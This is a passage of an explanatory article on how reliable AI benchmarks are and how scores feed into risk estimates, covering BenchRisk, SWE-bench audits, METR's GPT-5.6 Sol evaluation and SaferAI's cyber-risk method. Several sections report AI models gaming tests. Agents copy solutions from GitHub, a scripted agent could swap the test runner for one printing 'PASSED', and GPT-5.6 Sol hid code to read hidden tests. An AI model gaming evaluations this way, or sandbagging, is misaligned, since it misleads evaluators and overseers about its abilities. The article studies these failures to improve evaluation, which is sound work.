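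One of the failure modes is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like. This lets them keep whichever changes happen to raise the score, including changes that help with nothing else. The severity is 0.8, so the risk before mitigation is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The organisers of AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, restrict such runs, and BenchRisk assumes that this cuts the likelihood by 0.7:

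remaining risk = (1 − 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.24

credit = 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56

WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and receives no credit here. BenchRisk adds up a benchmark's credits in each dimension and converts the total to a scale from 0 (no known risk mitigated) to 100 (all known risk mitigated).

Two benchmarks can also reduce the same risk in different ways. For example, developers with access to a benchmark's grader could build it into their product and block every answer it would mark down. AILuminate gets about 0.7 points because its organisers keep the grader secret. WinoGrande gets about 0.8 because it grades against a plain list of answers, which has no legitimate use inside a product.

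### AILuminate's lead and the low longevity scores

The table shows seven of the 26 benchmarks. ARC-AGI is a set of abstract puzzles, and developers cannot see the test puzzles in its private version.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI (private) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
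| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 | 40 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 | 38 |

Twenty of the 26 benchmarks score 11 or less on longevity. McGregor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the academic practice of publishing test data so that others can reproduce the results. They want only the benchmarks that people use for real-world decisions to adopt more of these precautions, and don't want every benchmark to become secret.

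A benchmark's mean score can hide a serious weakness. WinoGrande has the highest consistency score of all 26 benchmarks, but that score doesn't show whether a model has memorised the answers. BenchRisk also reports each benchmark's lowest score, which is probably more useful for making decisions.

AILuminate's lead calls for some caution because the ranking is not independent evidence. BenchRisk's team includes people who worked on AILuminate, its predecessor and BBQ. Three benchmarks, apparently these three, were scored by their own authors, and the BenchRisk team then confirmed the scores. The list of failure modes also began as a record of problems the MLCommons group found while building AILuminate and its predecessor, so AILuminate's designers had already worked on many of them. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that building the list this way tends to favour early benchmarks, and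 that benchmarks scored from public documents alone probably score too low. AILuminate's secrecy may well still justify a high longevity score.

To see whether different people would reach the same scores, five of the researchers separately assessed BBQ. They all agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations, one person dissented on 33, and they split three to two on 46. On average, two raters agreed about 79% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53. This is moderate agreement about whether BBQ's designers had adopted each mitigation. The exercise did not test the numbers attached to the mitigations, which came from expert judgement. If the severity of unlimited runs were 0.5 instead of 0.8, for example, AILuminate's credit for restricting them would fall from 0.56 to 0.35.

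### What BenchRisk shares with FMEA

Like FMEA, BenchRisk multiplies ratings of severity and likelihood and accounts for existing controls. But an FMEA team estimates how often each failure happens, while BenchRisk bases likelihood entirely on precautions. A benchmark with a flawless answer key but no documented checks could therefore score lower than one with a documented check that missed half the errors.

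BenchRisk also defines severity more narrowly than FMEA does. It measures damage to the benchmark, so an error gets the same rating whether a hospital or a student relies on the result. An FMEA team would trace the effect to the decision based on that result and the people the decision affects.

BenchRisk's most important omission is a separate detection rating. Suppose two failures each have a remaining risk of 0.24. In one, the grading server crashes halfway through a test, and everybody notices. In the other, a developer has trained a model on the test questions, and the result looks like an ordinary good score. BenchRisk scores these failures the same. An FMEA team might rate the crash 1 for detection and the training 9, because the training is harder to notice, and so deal with the training first. Some of BenchRisk's checks do detect problems, such as testing whether a model that helped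 write the questions has an unfair advantage on them. But BenchRisk counts these checks as reductions in likelihood or severity, which hides how much those reductions depend on somebody noticing the problem.

### Whether the scores predict anything

A low BenchRisk score should mean that users are more likely to reach a wrong conclusion. McGregor and colleagues tested a narrower claim, that benchmarks with high longevity scores take longer to saturate. A benchmark saturates when models reach the top of its scale and it can no longer separate them. The team found seven benchmarks that were at least a year old and had a human baseline, then measured how quickly models passed that baseline.

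Between 2019 and mid-2024, models improved more slowly on the private version of ARC-AGI than on the other six benchmarks. This fits the prediction, but McGregor and colleagues consider the sample far too small for a conclusion. Progress may have been slow because the puzzles were harder, not because they were secret. Saturation is also only one way a benchmark can mislead people.

ARC-AGI's organisers limited the number of runs, but competitors still made about 10,000 over four years, and the organisers now suspect that entries have become tuned to the private puzzles. The "Unlimited runs" failure mode on BenchRisk's list didn't describe this problem, so the BenchRisk team later proposed a new one.

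McGregor and colleagues also compared their scores with those from BetterBench, an earlier assessment of benchmark quality, and found no significant relationship. They suggest that the two methods measure different things, which is plausible because making test data accessible raises a benchmark's BetterBench score but often lowers its BenchRisk score. Still, the comparison does not support BenchRisk. A better test would be to score a group of benchmarks and then audit their items for faults. Auditors have found many faults in coding benchmarks, but the best-known audits cover the SWE-bench family, which is not among the 26 benchmarks scored with BenchRisk.

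### SWE-bench Verified: unfair tests and memorised answers

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report from an open-source Python project and has to repair the code. The repair passes if it satisfies hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. OpenAI created this set of 500 tasks in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates for unfair tests and unclear instructions.

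OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what that review missed. In February 2026, after the best score had crept from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular repair. One task asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code, and the tests then looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions. A correct repair under another name failed.
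- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work the instructions didn't mention. One project had fixed three bugs at once, and the task described only one of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If those 82 were impossible and the other 418 sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, barely above the best model's score at the time. Small differences between leading models' scores would then be very weak evidence of differences in skill.

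OpenAI also found contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include a benchmark's questions or answers. It had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or instructions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier. Because GPT-5 had been given the correct repair, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. These examples show that the models had been trained on some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

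The two faults reinforce each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection of roughly which version of the software had introduced it. An equally good programmer without that memory would probably have failed. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, and stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI was judging a test of its own products, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

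Different controls would have caught the two faults. For contamination, designers can keep tasks private, write new ones after a model's training ends, or probe models for memorised text, as OpenAI eventually did. For unfair tests, someone needs to write a correct solution that differs from the original and run the tests on it, since reading the task was evidently not enough. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applied this check to SWE-Gym, a similar collection used for training, with two AI models as auditors. The paper reported tests that rejected a valid repair in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, although for 128 of those, only one of the two models upheld the verdict.

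Tests can also be too lenient. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that when another group strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, about 20% of the previously passing repairs in the top 30 submissions failed, and all 30 submissions changed rank. Lenient tests raise scores and overly strict ones lower them, so a total can look about right even when many individual grades are wrong. To control for lenient tests, evaluators can submit plausible but incorrect solutions and check that the tests reject them.

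### SWE-Bench Pro: a control for the wrong mechanism

In the same February post, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its designers had tried to limit contamination. According to Scale AI, which publishes the benchmark, the 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences should deter companies from training on the code. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, but the choice of licence doesn't affect whether the tests are fair.

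By July 2026, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The problems were strict tests, missing requirements, lenient tests and misleading instructions. The engineers reported lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The agents may have reported fewer because a wrong solution that passes leaves no failed run to investigate.

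Other audits of the same tasks produced very different totals. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removed only tasks with specific published evidence against them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the benchmark for Scale AI and counted every task that needed its own change, however small.

| Audit | Tasks | Share of 731 | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One to More, More to One* | 113 | 15% | Tasks removed because of published evidence |
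| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | 27% | Broken tasks |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 | 34% | Broken tasks |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 | 66% | Tasks repaired or removed |

The 66% is not an error rate. In 223 of those 480 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, for example to make the grader run the relevant tests instead of the project's entire collection. None of these totals gives the number of wrong grades, which a developer would need to judge how far to distrust an old score.

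Dan and colleagues used a check that could have caught the unfair tests before release. After repairing an instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the correct solution, and they kept the repair only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. The whole review took 23 engineers 404 hours, a small effort compared with eight months of misleading scores.

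The researchers also found that agents could pass without solving the task. One leading model had copied solutions from GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, on 351 tasks it passed. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The old grader ran in the same environment the agent had just used, so a scripted agent could get full marks by replacing the program that runs the tests with one that printed "PASSED". The new version cuts the agent off from the internet and grades its work in a fresh copy of the environment.

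On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 99.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The repaired benchmark is more accurate, but it can no longer distinguish between the best systems. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, the systems' scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, though a single task changes a score by about 2 points.

### Tasks that expire and clocks that run out

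Some benchmarks are sound at release and break later. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work through a computer's command line. Reviewers had checked its tasks and tried to exploit them before release, but within months more than 50 defect reports from users were open. The audit led to repairs in 28 of the 89 tasks. In 43% of those 28, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a website.

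The simplest control is to keep rerunning each task's known correct solution and investigate any failure. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this control for outside changes because the cheaper AI auditors agreed poorly about them (kappas of 0.21 to 0.41).

The repairs affected scores much more than ranks. On a line fitted to 19 agents' scores, 70% before the repairs corresponds to about 75% after. The rankings before and after correlated at 0.958, although one agent climbed three places. The old version would usually have been adequate for choosing an agent, but anyone who required a score of 75% could have rejected one that met that standard after the repairs.

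Time limits can mislead users too. More than half of the failed attempts on the repaired version ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored 20 points lower in one harness (the software that gives a model its tools) than in another, but the gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues gave it more time. A user could easily have mistaken slowness for inability, but testing at two time limits would have revealed the difference.

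### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

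The time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

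Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It cheats in five attempts, and in the other five it succeeds twice and fails three times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so the scoring rule alone determines whether the model's time horizon is above or below 20 hours.

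Each rule for scoring cheating relies on an assumption about what the model would have done without the loophole. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would never have solved the task, which probably underestimates its ability. Counting cheating as success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would otherwise have done as well in them as in its honest ones, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when stuck. Discarding attempts also removes scarce data. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person eight hours or more, and the exclusions left several informative long tasks with no results.

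A reader could mistake any one of these numbers for the model's ability, but METR says that none of them is a robust measurement, because the model could reach hidden tests and answers from inside the test environment. METR detected enough of the cheating to expose the problem but did not prevent it. Before the evaluation, a tester could have tried to break each task, moved the answers out of reach and graded the work elsewhere, as Dan and colleagues did. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might help.

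METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was unlikely to enable fully automated AI research, based on scores OpenAI had supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to approve the post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Someone who read only the "11.3 hours" figure could have thought METR's own test supported its judgement.

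### Failure modes of the airline's test

The airline can analyse its 1,000 refund questions in the same way. These are four hypothetical rows from such an analysis:

| Failure mode | Mechanism | Effect on score | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer fails | The grader looks for "30 days" and the assistant writes "thirty days" | Too low | Staff who haven't seen the key answer from the policy, and the grader must accept their answers |
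| A wrong answer passes | The answer gives both the old and new deadlines, and the grader finds the new one | Too high | Submit answers with known mistakes |
| The assistant copies the key | Someone saved the answer key in the policy archive, where the retriever finds it | Too high | Search the archive for test questions, and hold some questions back |
| The key goes out of date | A fare rule changes after the airline writes the test | Either way | Recheck every affected answer when a rule changes |

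The airline could start with a check that Dan and colleagues ran on their finished benchmark. They submitted the known correct solution to every task, which should always pass, and then an empty one, which should always fail. The airline would grade 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 blank ones. This would catch a broken grading script within minutes, but it would miss all four faults in the table.

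## From a benchmark score to an estimate of harm

A failure rate measures how often a system fails on test items, so even an accurate one is not a probability of harm. Harm also depends on how often the same situation comes up in real use, what people do after the failure, which controls stop it, and how much the victim loses. Touzet and colleagues similarly describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output.

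Suppose the airline has reduced false refund answers to 1% on a sound test. To estimate how much these answers cost customers in a year, it needs four more numbers. The values here are invented.

| Factor | Value | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Refund questions a year | 100,000 | Chat logs |
| False answers | 1% | Benchmark |
| False answers that get past the controls | 80% | Planted errors |
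| Misled customers who lose money | 5% | Follow-up survey |
| Average loss | $300 | Fare differences and past disputes |

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.80 × 0.05 × $300 = $12,000

The assistant gives 1,000 false answers, and 40 of them cost a customer money. The chance that a refund question ends in a loss is therefore 0.04%, below the 1% failure rate. Another airline could run the same assistant, get the same score and do much more harm. If nobody there checked the answers and 30% of misled customers lost money, 300 customers would lose a total of $90,000.

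Each factor has to be estimated on the cases that remain after applying the previous one. If the assistant mostly gives false answers about long-haul trips, the average loss across all fares is the wrong number. If the customers it misleads lose $900 on average, the total rises to $36,000.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

For some failures, 1% would be far too high. The assistant might show a customer someone else's booking details, and the airline may want to claim that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit of 3/*n*, used earlier to set test sizes, is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

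(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 trials with no failures. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the same limit requires about 47,000 trials.

The trials must also come from the conditions of use, and the grader must detect every failure. If the airline rewords each of 1,000 questions 30 times, it has 30,000 prompts. But if the assistant treats all the rewordings of a question alike, they count as only 1,000 trials, and the limit is 3 in 1,000. If the grader detects only half of the leaks, the limit doubles.

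Few benchmarks are large enough to support claims about rare failures. A chatbot that passed all 1,000 of AILuminate's official prompts in a category could still fail on 0.3% of similar prompts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a much stricter standard from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure, so manufacturers also have to rely on analysis of the parts and their backups.

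### Safety margins

Engineers often multiply an estimate by a safety factor to allow for what they don't know. Yu and colleagues suggest doing the same with benchmarks, by treating the failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a margin for gaps in the test, changes in conditions and unstable model behaviour. They say the margin could be set using conservative assumptions or expert judgement, but don't propose a number.

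Choosing a margin is difficult. In the earlier example, the airline's test contained too few questions about changed rules, and weighting them correctly raised the expected error rate from 6% to about 14%. Doubling the test result to 12% would not have covered even this one fault. A benchmark rate can also be too high, since a test made up of attacks will probably overstate how often ordinary customers get a bad answer. It makes sense to correct for the known differences between test and use first, then add a margin for the rest.

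### Weighting failures by how often people ask

A developer can often estimate exposure by counting what users ask. Yu and colleagues combine such counts with refusal rates:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from a safety benchmark called AIR 2024, and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. These are the results of putting their inputs into the formula:

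| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Estimated frequency | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 0.000011 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 0.000069 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 0.0015 | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 0.0090 | 9,000 |

For the same inputs, Yu and colleagues' main table gives different values for the last two frequencies, 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content. Their appendix reverses the two refusal rates, which gives 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content, so the main table seems to have swapped both the refusal rates and the results. The printed results make violence look like the more common problem, but sexual content is about 6 to 10 times as frequent with either set of refusal rates.

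The calculation assumes that the model refuses real users' requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's. It also counts every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, although a supportive reply to someone who mentions self-harm may be what that person needs. Yu and colleagues accept that WildChat is not a representative sample, and aim only to show that even rough prevalence data can change how people read a benchmark.

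Frequency also doesn't measure severity. Self-harm has the lowest estimated frequency in the table, but one bad reply to a suicidal user could do more damage than thousands of explicit stories.

Yu and colleagues include severity in a small test of chatbots' replies to US teenagers with mental-health problems. They estimate a monthly "burden" of potential harm from the number of conversations, the severity of each scenario and how far the replies fall short of good counselling. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave replies rated below "good" 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Yu and colleagues attributed 59% of use to its platform, compared with 3% to Claude.

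Dividing the burden by the number of interactions reverses the order, giving about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5. A health authority deciding where to intervene would probably want the total, while a parent choosing between the two chatbots would want the figure per interaction.

### An annual bill for copyright failures

Yu and colleagues also use a benchmark result to estimate how much a hypothetical platform with about 1,000 daily users might pay each year because users trick its model into reproducing copyrighted text. They use GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on HarmBench for copyright requests combined with jailbreaks.

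| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.6% | HarmBench |
| Share of queries that are copyright jailbreaks | 1% | Share of WildChat queries with known jailbreak patterns |
| Share of failures that lead to a legal claim | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
| Queries a year | 3.6 million | About 10 a day per user |
| Loss per claim | $31,591 | US statutory damages, 2011–2020 |

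0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,600,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000

Rounding each factor to a power of ten, or half of one, gives about $10,000. The first four factors multiply to 0.43 claims a year, so the platform would pay nothing in about two years out of three and far more than $14,000 in some of the others.

The weakest factor is the share of queries that are copyright jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues had no data on how many jailbreaks concern copyright, so they used the share of queries that are jailbreaks of any kind. If only 1 in 20 jailbreaks concerned copyright, the estimate would drop to about $700. But people can also ask for a paywalled article without a jailbreak, and the 1% may not include those requests.

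The 0.2% estimate of claims per failure comes from dividing 3,944 lawsuits by about 2 million takedown notices. Copyright owners can only complain about copies they find, and they will rarely see a private chat, so the true rate is probably lower.

The loss per claim, by contrast, is too low, because $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale. An expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards can raise substantially. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average would be about $400,000 and the annual estimate about $175,000.

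Yu and colleagues discuss an objection from Dobbe, a safety researcher, that this kind of arithmetic may not suit AI, where failures often come from interactions between people and software. They reply that nuclear power and aviation face the same difficulty. Engineers in those fields still use rough probabilities to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to a risk, then add safety factors and other kinds of analysis. This is a good reason to write the factors down, but it gives less support to the result, which reasonable changes to a single input can move to $700 or $175,000.

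### Asking experts what a score implies

For deliberate misuse, even rough counts may not exist, because criminals don't publish how often they try and fail. In a pilot study published in March 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts for estimates instead. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 "capture the flag" tasks in which a solver has to break into a practice system or decode something to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench measures each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it.

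The scenario was a cybercrime group attacking a large company, and the pilot covered only the step of developing and deploying malware. Researchers showed the experts five tasks, which had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve. The researchers told them to assume that the group had full access to the model's abilities and would succeed 25% of the time without AI, a figure that came from professional forecasters.

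Of twenty experts invited, seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two of the seven who had misunderstood what was asked. The remaining five put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

The second range is wide because the two discussion groups disagreed. One group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard technical puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development is much messier than solving separate puzzles, so success on the puzzles showed little. The researchers concluded that building more capture-the-flag tests would not settle the disagreement. They recommended tests closer to real attacks, including uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI.

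The pilot is now mainly of historical interest. Experts had only 15 minutes for each task, and some felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty raised their estimates. The models have also improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55–60% later that year (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). The 30–35% estimate doesn't apply to the later model.

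### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, SaferAI, the organisation behind the pilot, published a method for estimating the harm from a whole attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* divides the work into six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity this gives 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is realistic and in which AI could make a difference.
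2. **Split each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The chance of success is in turn the product of the chances at each stage of the attack.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** Analysts use past cases and statistics to estimate every factor without AI, and a specialist reviews the result. To test this review, the researchers falsified 3 of 12 probabilities before sending them to one specialist, who objected to all three.
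4. **Choose a benchmark for each factor.** Its tasks should be relevant to the factor and possible to rank by difficulty, and the best models should not yet be close to full marks.
5. **Ask experts about AI's effect.** The experts consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each, they assume that it is the hardest task a model can reliably solve and estimate the factor. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Then they discuss their answers and revise them.
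6. **Combine the estimates.** A program picks an expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the total harm. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible totals.

The second step shows how small effects can add up. Suppose AI increases the number of attackers by 20%, attempts by 25%, the chance of success by 50% and the damage by 10%. The expected harm rises by a factor of

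1.20 × 1.25 × 1.50 × 1.10 ≈ 2.5

A benchmark used only to estimate the chance of success would miss a large part of this increase. SaferAI calls each of these increases "uplift", although the word usually means an increase in a person's chance of succeeding at a task.

### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid outsiders to find. For each scenario, they compared the baseline with attackers who had the best AI of October 2025, and with attackers whose AI could solve every task in both benchmarks.

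Finding experts was the main constraint. The researchers approached 43, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, because it alone required about 50 estimates from each of them in each of two rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios while playing five different security specialists, and one human expert checked these estimates for implausible values.

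Expected harm with the AI of the time exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase, which Claude attributed to AI's help in writing personalised emails and researching targets. The estimates were higher still for AI that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. Claude's explanation was that the tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction probably comes from the shape of Claude's estimates. For a factor such as damage, the method calculates the average as

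(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values. With a best guess of 10 and a range from 1 to 100, the average is 23.5. If the best guess stays at 10 but the range narrows to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, so expected harm could fall even when its best guess had not changed.

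### How the language model compared with the experts

The researchers could compare Claude with human experts only on the ransomware scenario that both had estimated. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the experts'.

These differences multiply too. If Claude's estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each half of the experts', its total would be one-eighth of theirs. In some cases, the experts expected an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as the one Claude estimated.

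Claude also made logical errors. It sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said such a model could also solve all the easier ones. Its five "specialists" agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but all five were the same model, so their agreement is weak reassurance.

Murray and colleagues say that Claude's estimates resemble those of the more cautious human experts, and that its totals may be systematically too low. They also argue that a language model only needs to match human forecasters to be useful, because it is much faster and cheaper. That is reasonable, but nobody knows the true values, so the comparison can't show whether Claude was too low or the experts too high. Because eight scenarios rely on Claude, the study is better evidence that the method can run at this scale than that its totals are right.

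### Weak points in the method

The human experts in the cyber study disagreed with one another and varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should arguably give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. Another expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of it.

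SaferAI argues that asking experts for numbers shows exactly where they disagree. The pilot supports this, because it traced a vague dispute about AI and hacking to the specific question of whether skill at solving puzzles carries over to real attacks. But combining the experts' estimates doesn't resolve the dispute. If half of them expect a large effect and half expect almost none, the average represents neither view.

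**Steps depend on one another.** Touzet and colleagues note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook this. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of five steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 30% of the time. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying five of these gives a success rate of about 8%. The correct figure is

(0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.30, or 30%.

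It is almost four times as high because the attackers who get past the early steps are mostly the skilled ones.

SaferAI reduces this problem by defining a particular type of attacker for each scenario and asking experts for the chance of success at each step, assuming the previous step succeeded. In the example, an expert should answer 60% for the first step but 75% for the second. The method relies on experts to make this adjustment in their heads. It also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this omission in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They left out such links to keep the calculation manageable and say that later versions could add them.

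**The benchmarks stand in for skills they don't test.** Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access or information. Yet the largest increase with the AI of the time was for amateur phishing, which depends on social engineering. Murray and colleagues assume that ability on the benchmarks gives some indication of ability in other skills, and they list the lack of a suitable benchmark as a limitation.

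Using several benchmarks for each factor would be more realistic but much more work. With five levels on each of two benchmarks, an expert would have to consider 25 combinations instead of 5. An error in a benchmark score also affects every scenario that uses the score. If testers fail to get a model's best performance, or the model deliberately underperforms, all of those scenarios will underestimate the harm.

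**The results look more certain than they are.** The ranges cover the experts' uncertainty about each factor but not the error from the model's simplifications. These simplifications are that each step either succeeds or fails completely, attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and defenders don't improve in response. Rare disasters are a particular problem because experts have to include them in an average by intuition. Murray and colleagues would prefer to model them separately.

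They acknowledge all this and advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. They publish the figures because a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage is easier to prove wrong than a prediction of "significant" damage. They also point out that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their methods. These are good reasons to make the estimates and let others criticise them, but they don't justify a regulator setting a legal limit from the current numbers.

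For now, an estimate like this is most useful for deciding what to measure next. Suppose the airline thinks that anywhere from 1% to 20% of misled customers lose money. With the other factors unchanged, the annual loss could be anywhere from $2,400 to $48,000. Another 10,000 test questions would barely narrow that range. Following up with 400 customers who received false answers would help much more. If 20 of them had lost money, the range would shrink to roughly $7,000–$18,000.

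## Checking the estimates against trials and incidents

Risk models like SaferAI's rely on experts to judge how much an AI model would help an attacker. A randomised trial can check this kind of judgement by giving some people the model, withholding it from others, and comparing how many succeed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in a physical laboratory and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

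### A trial with 153 novices

The participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used language models.

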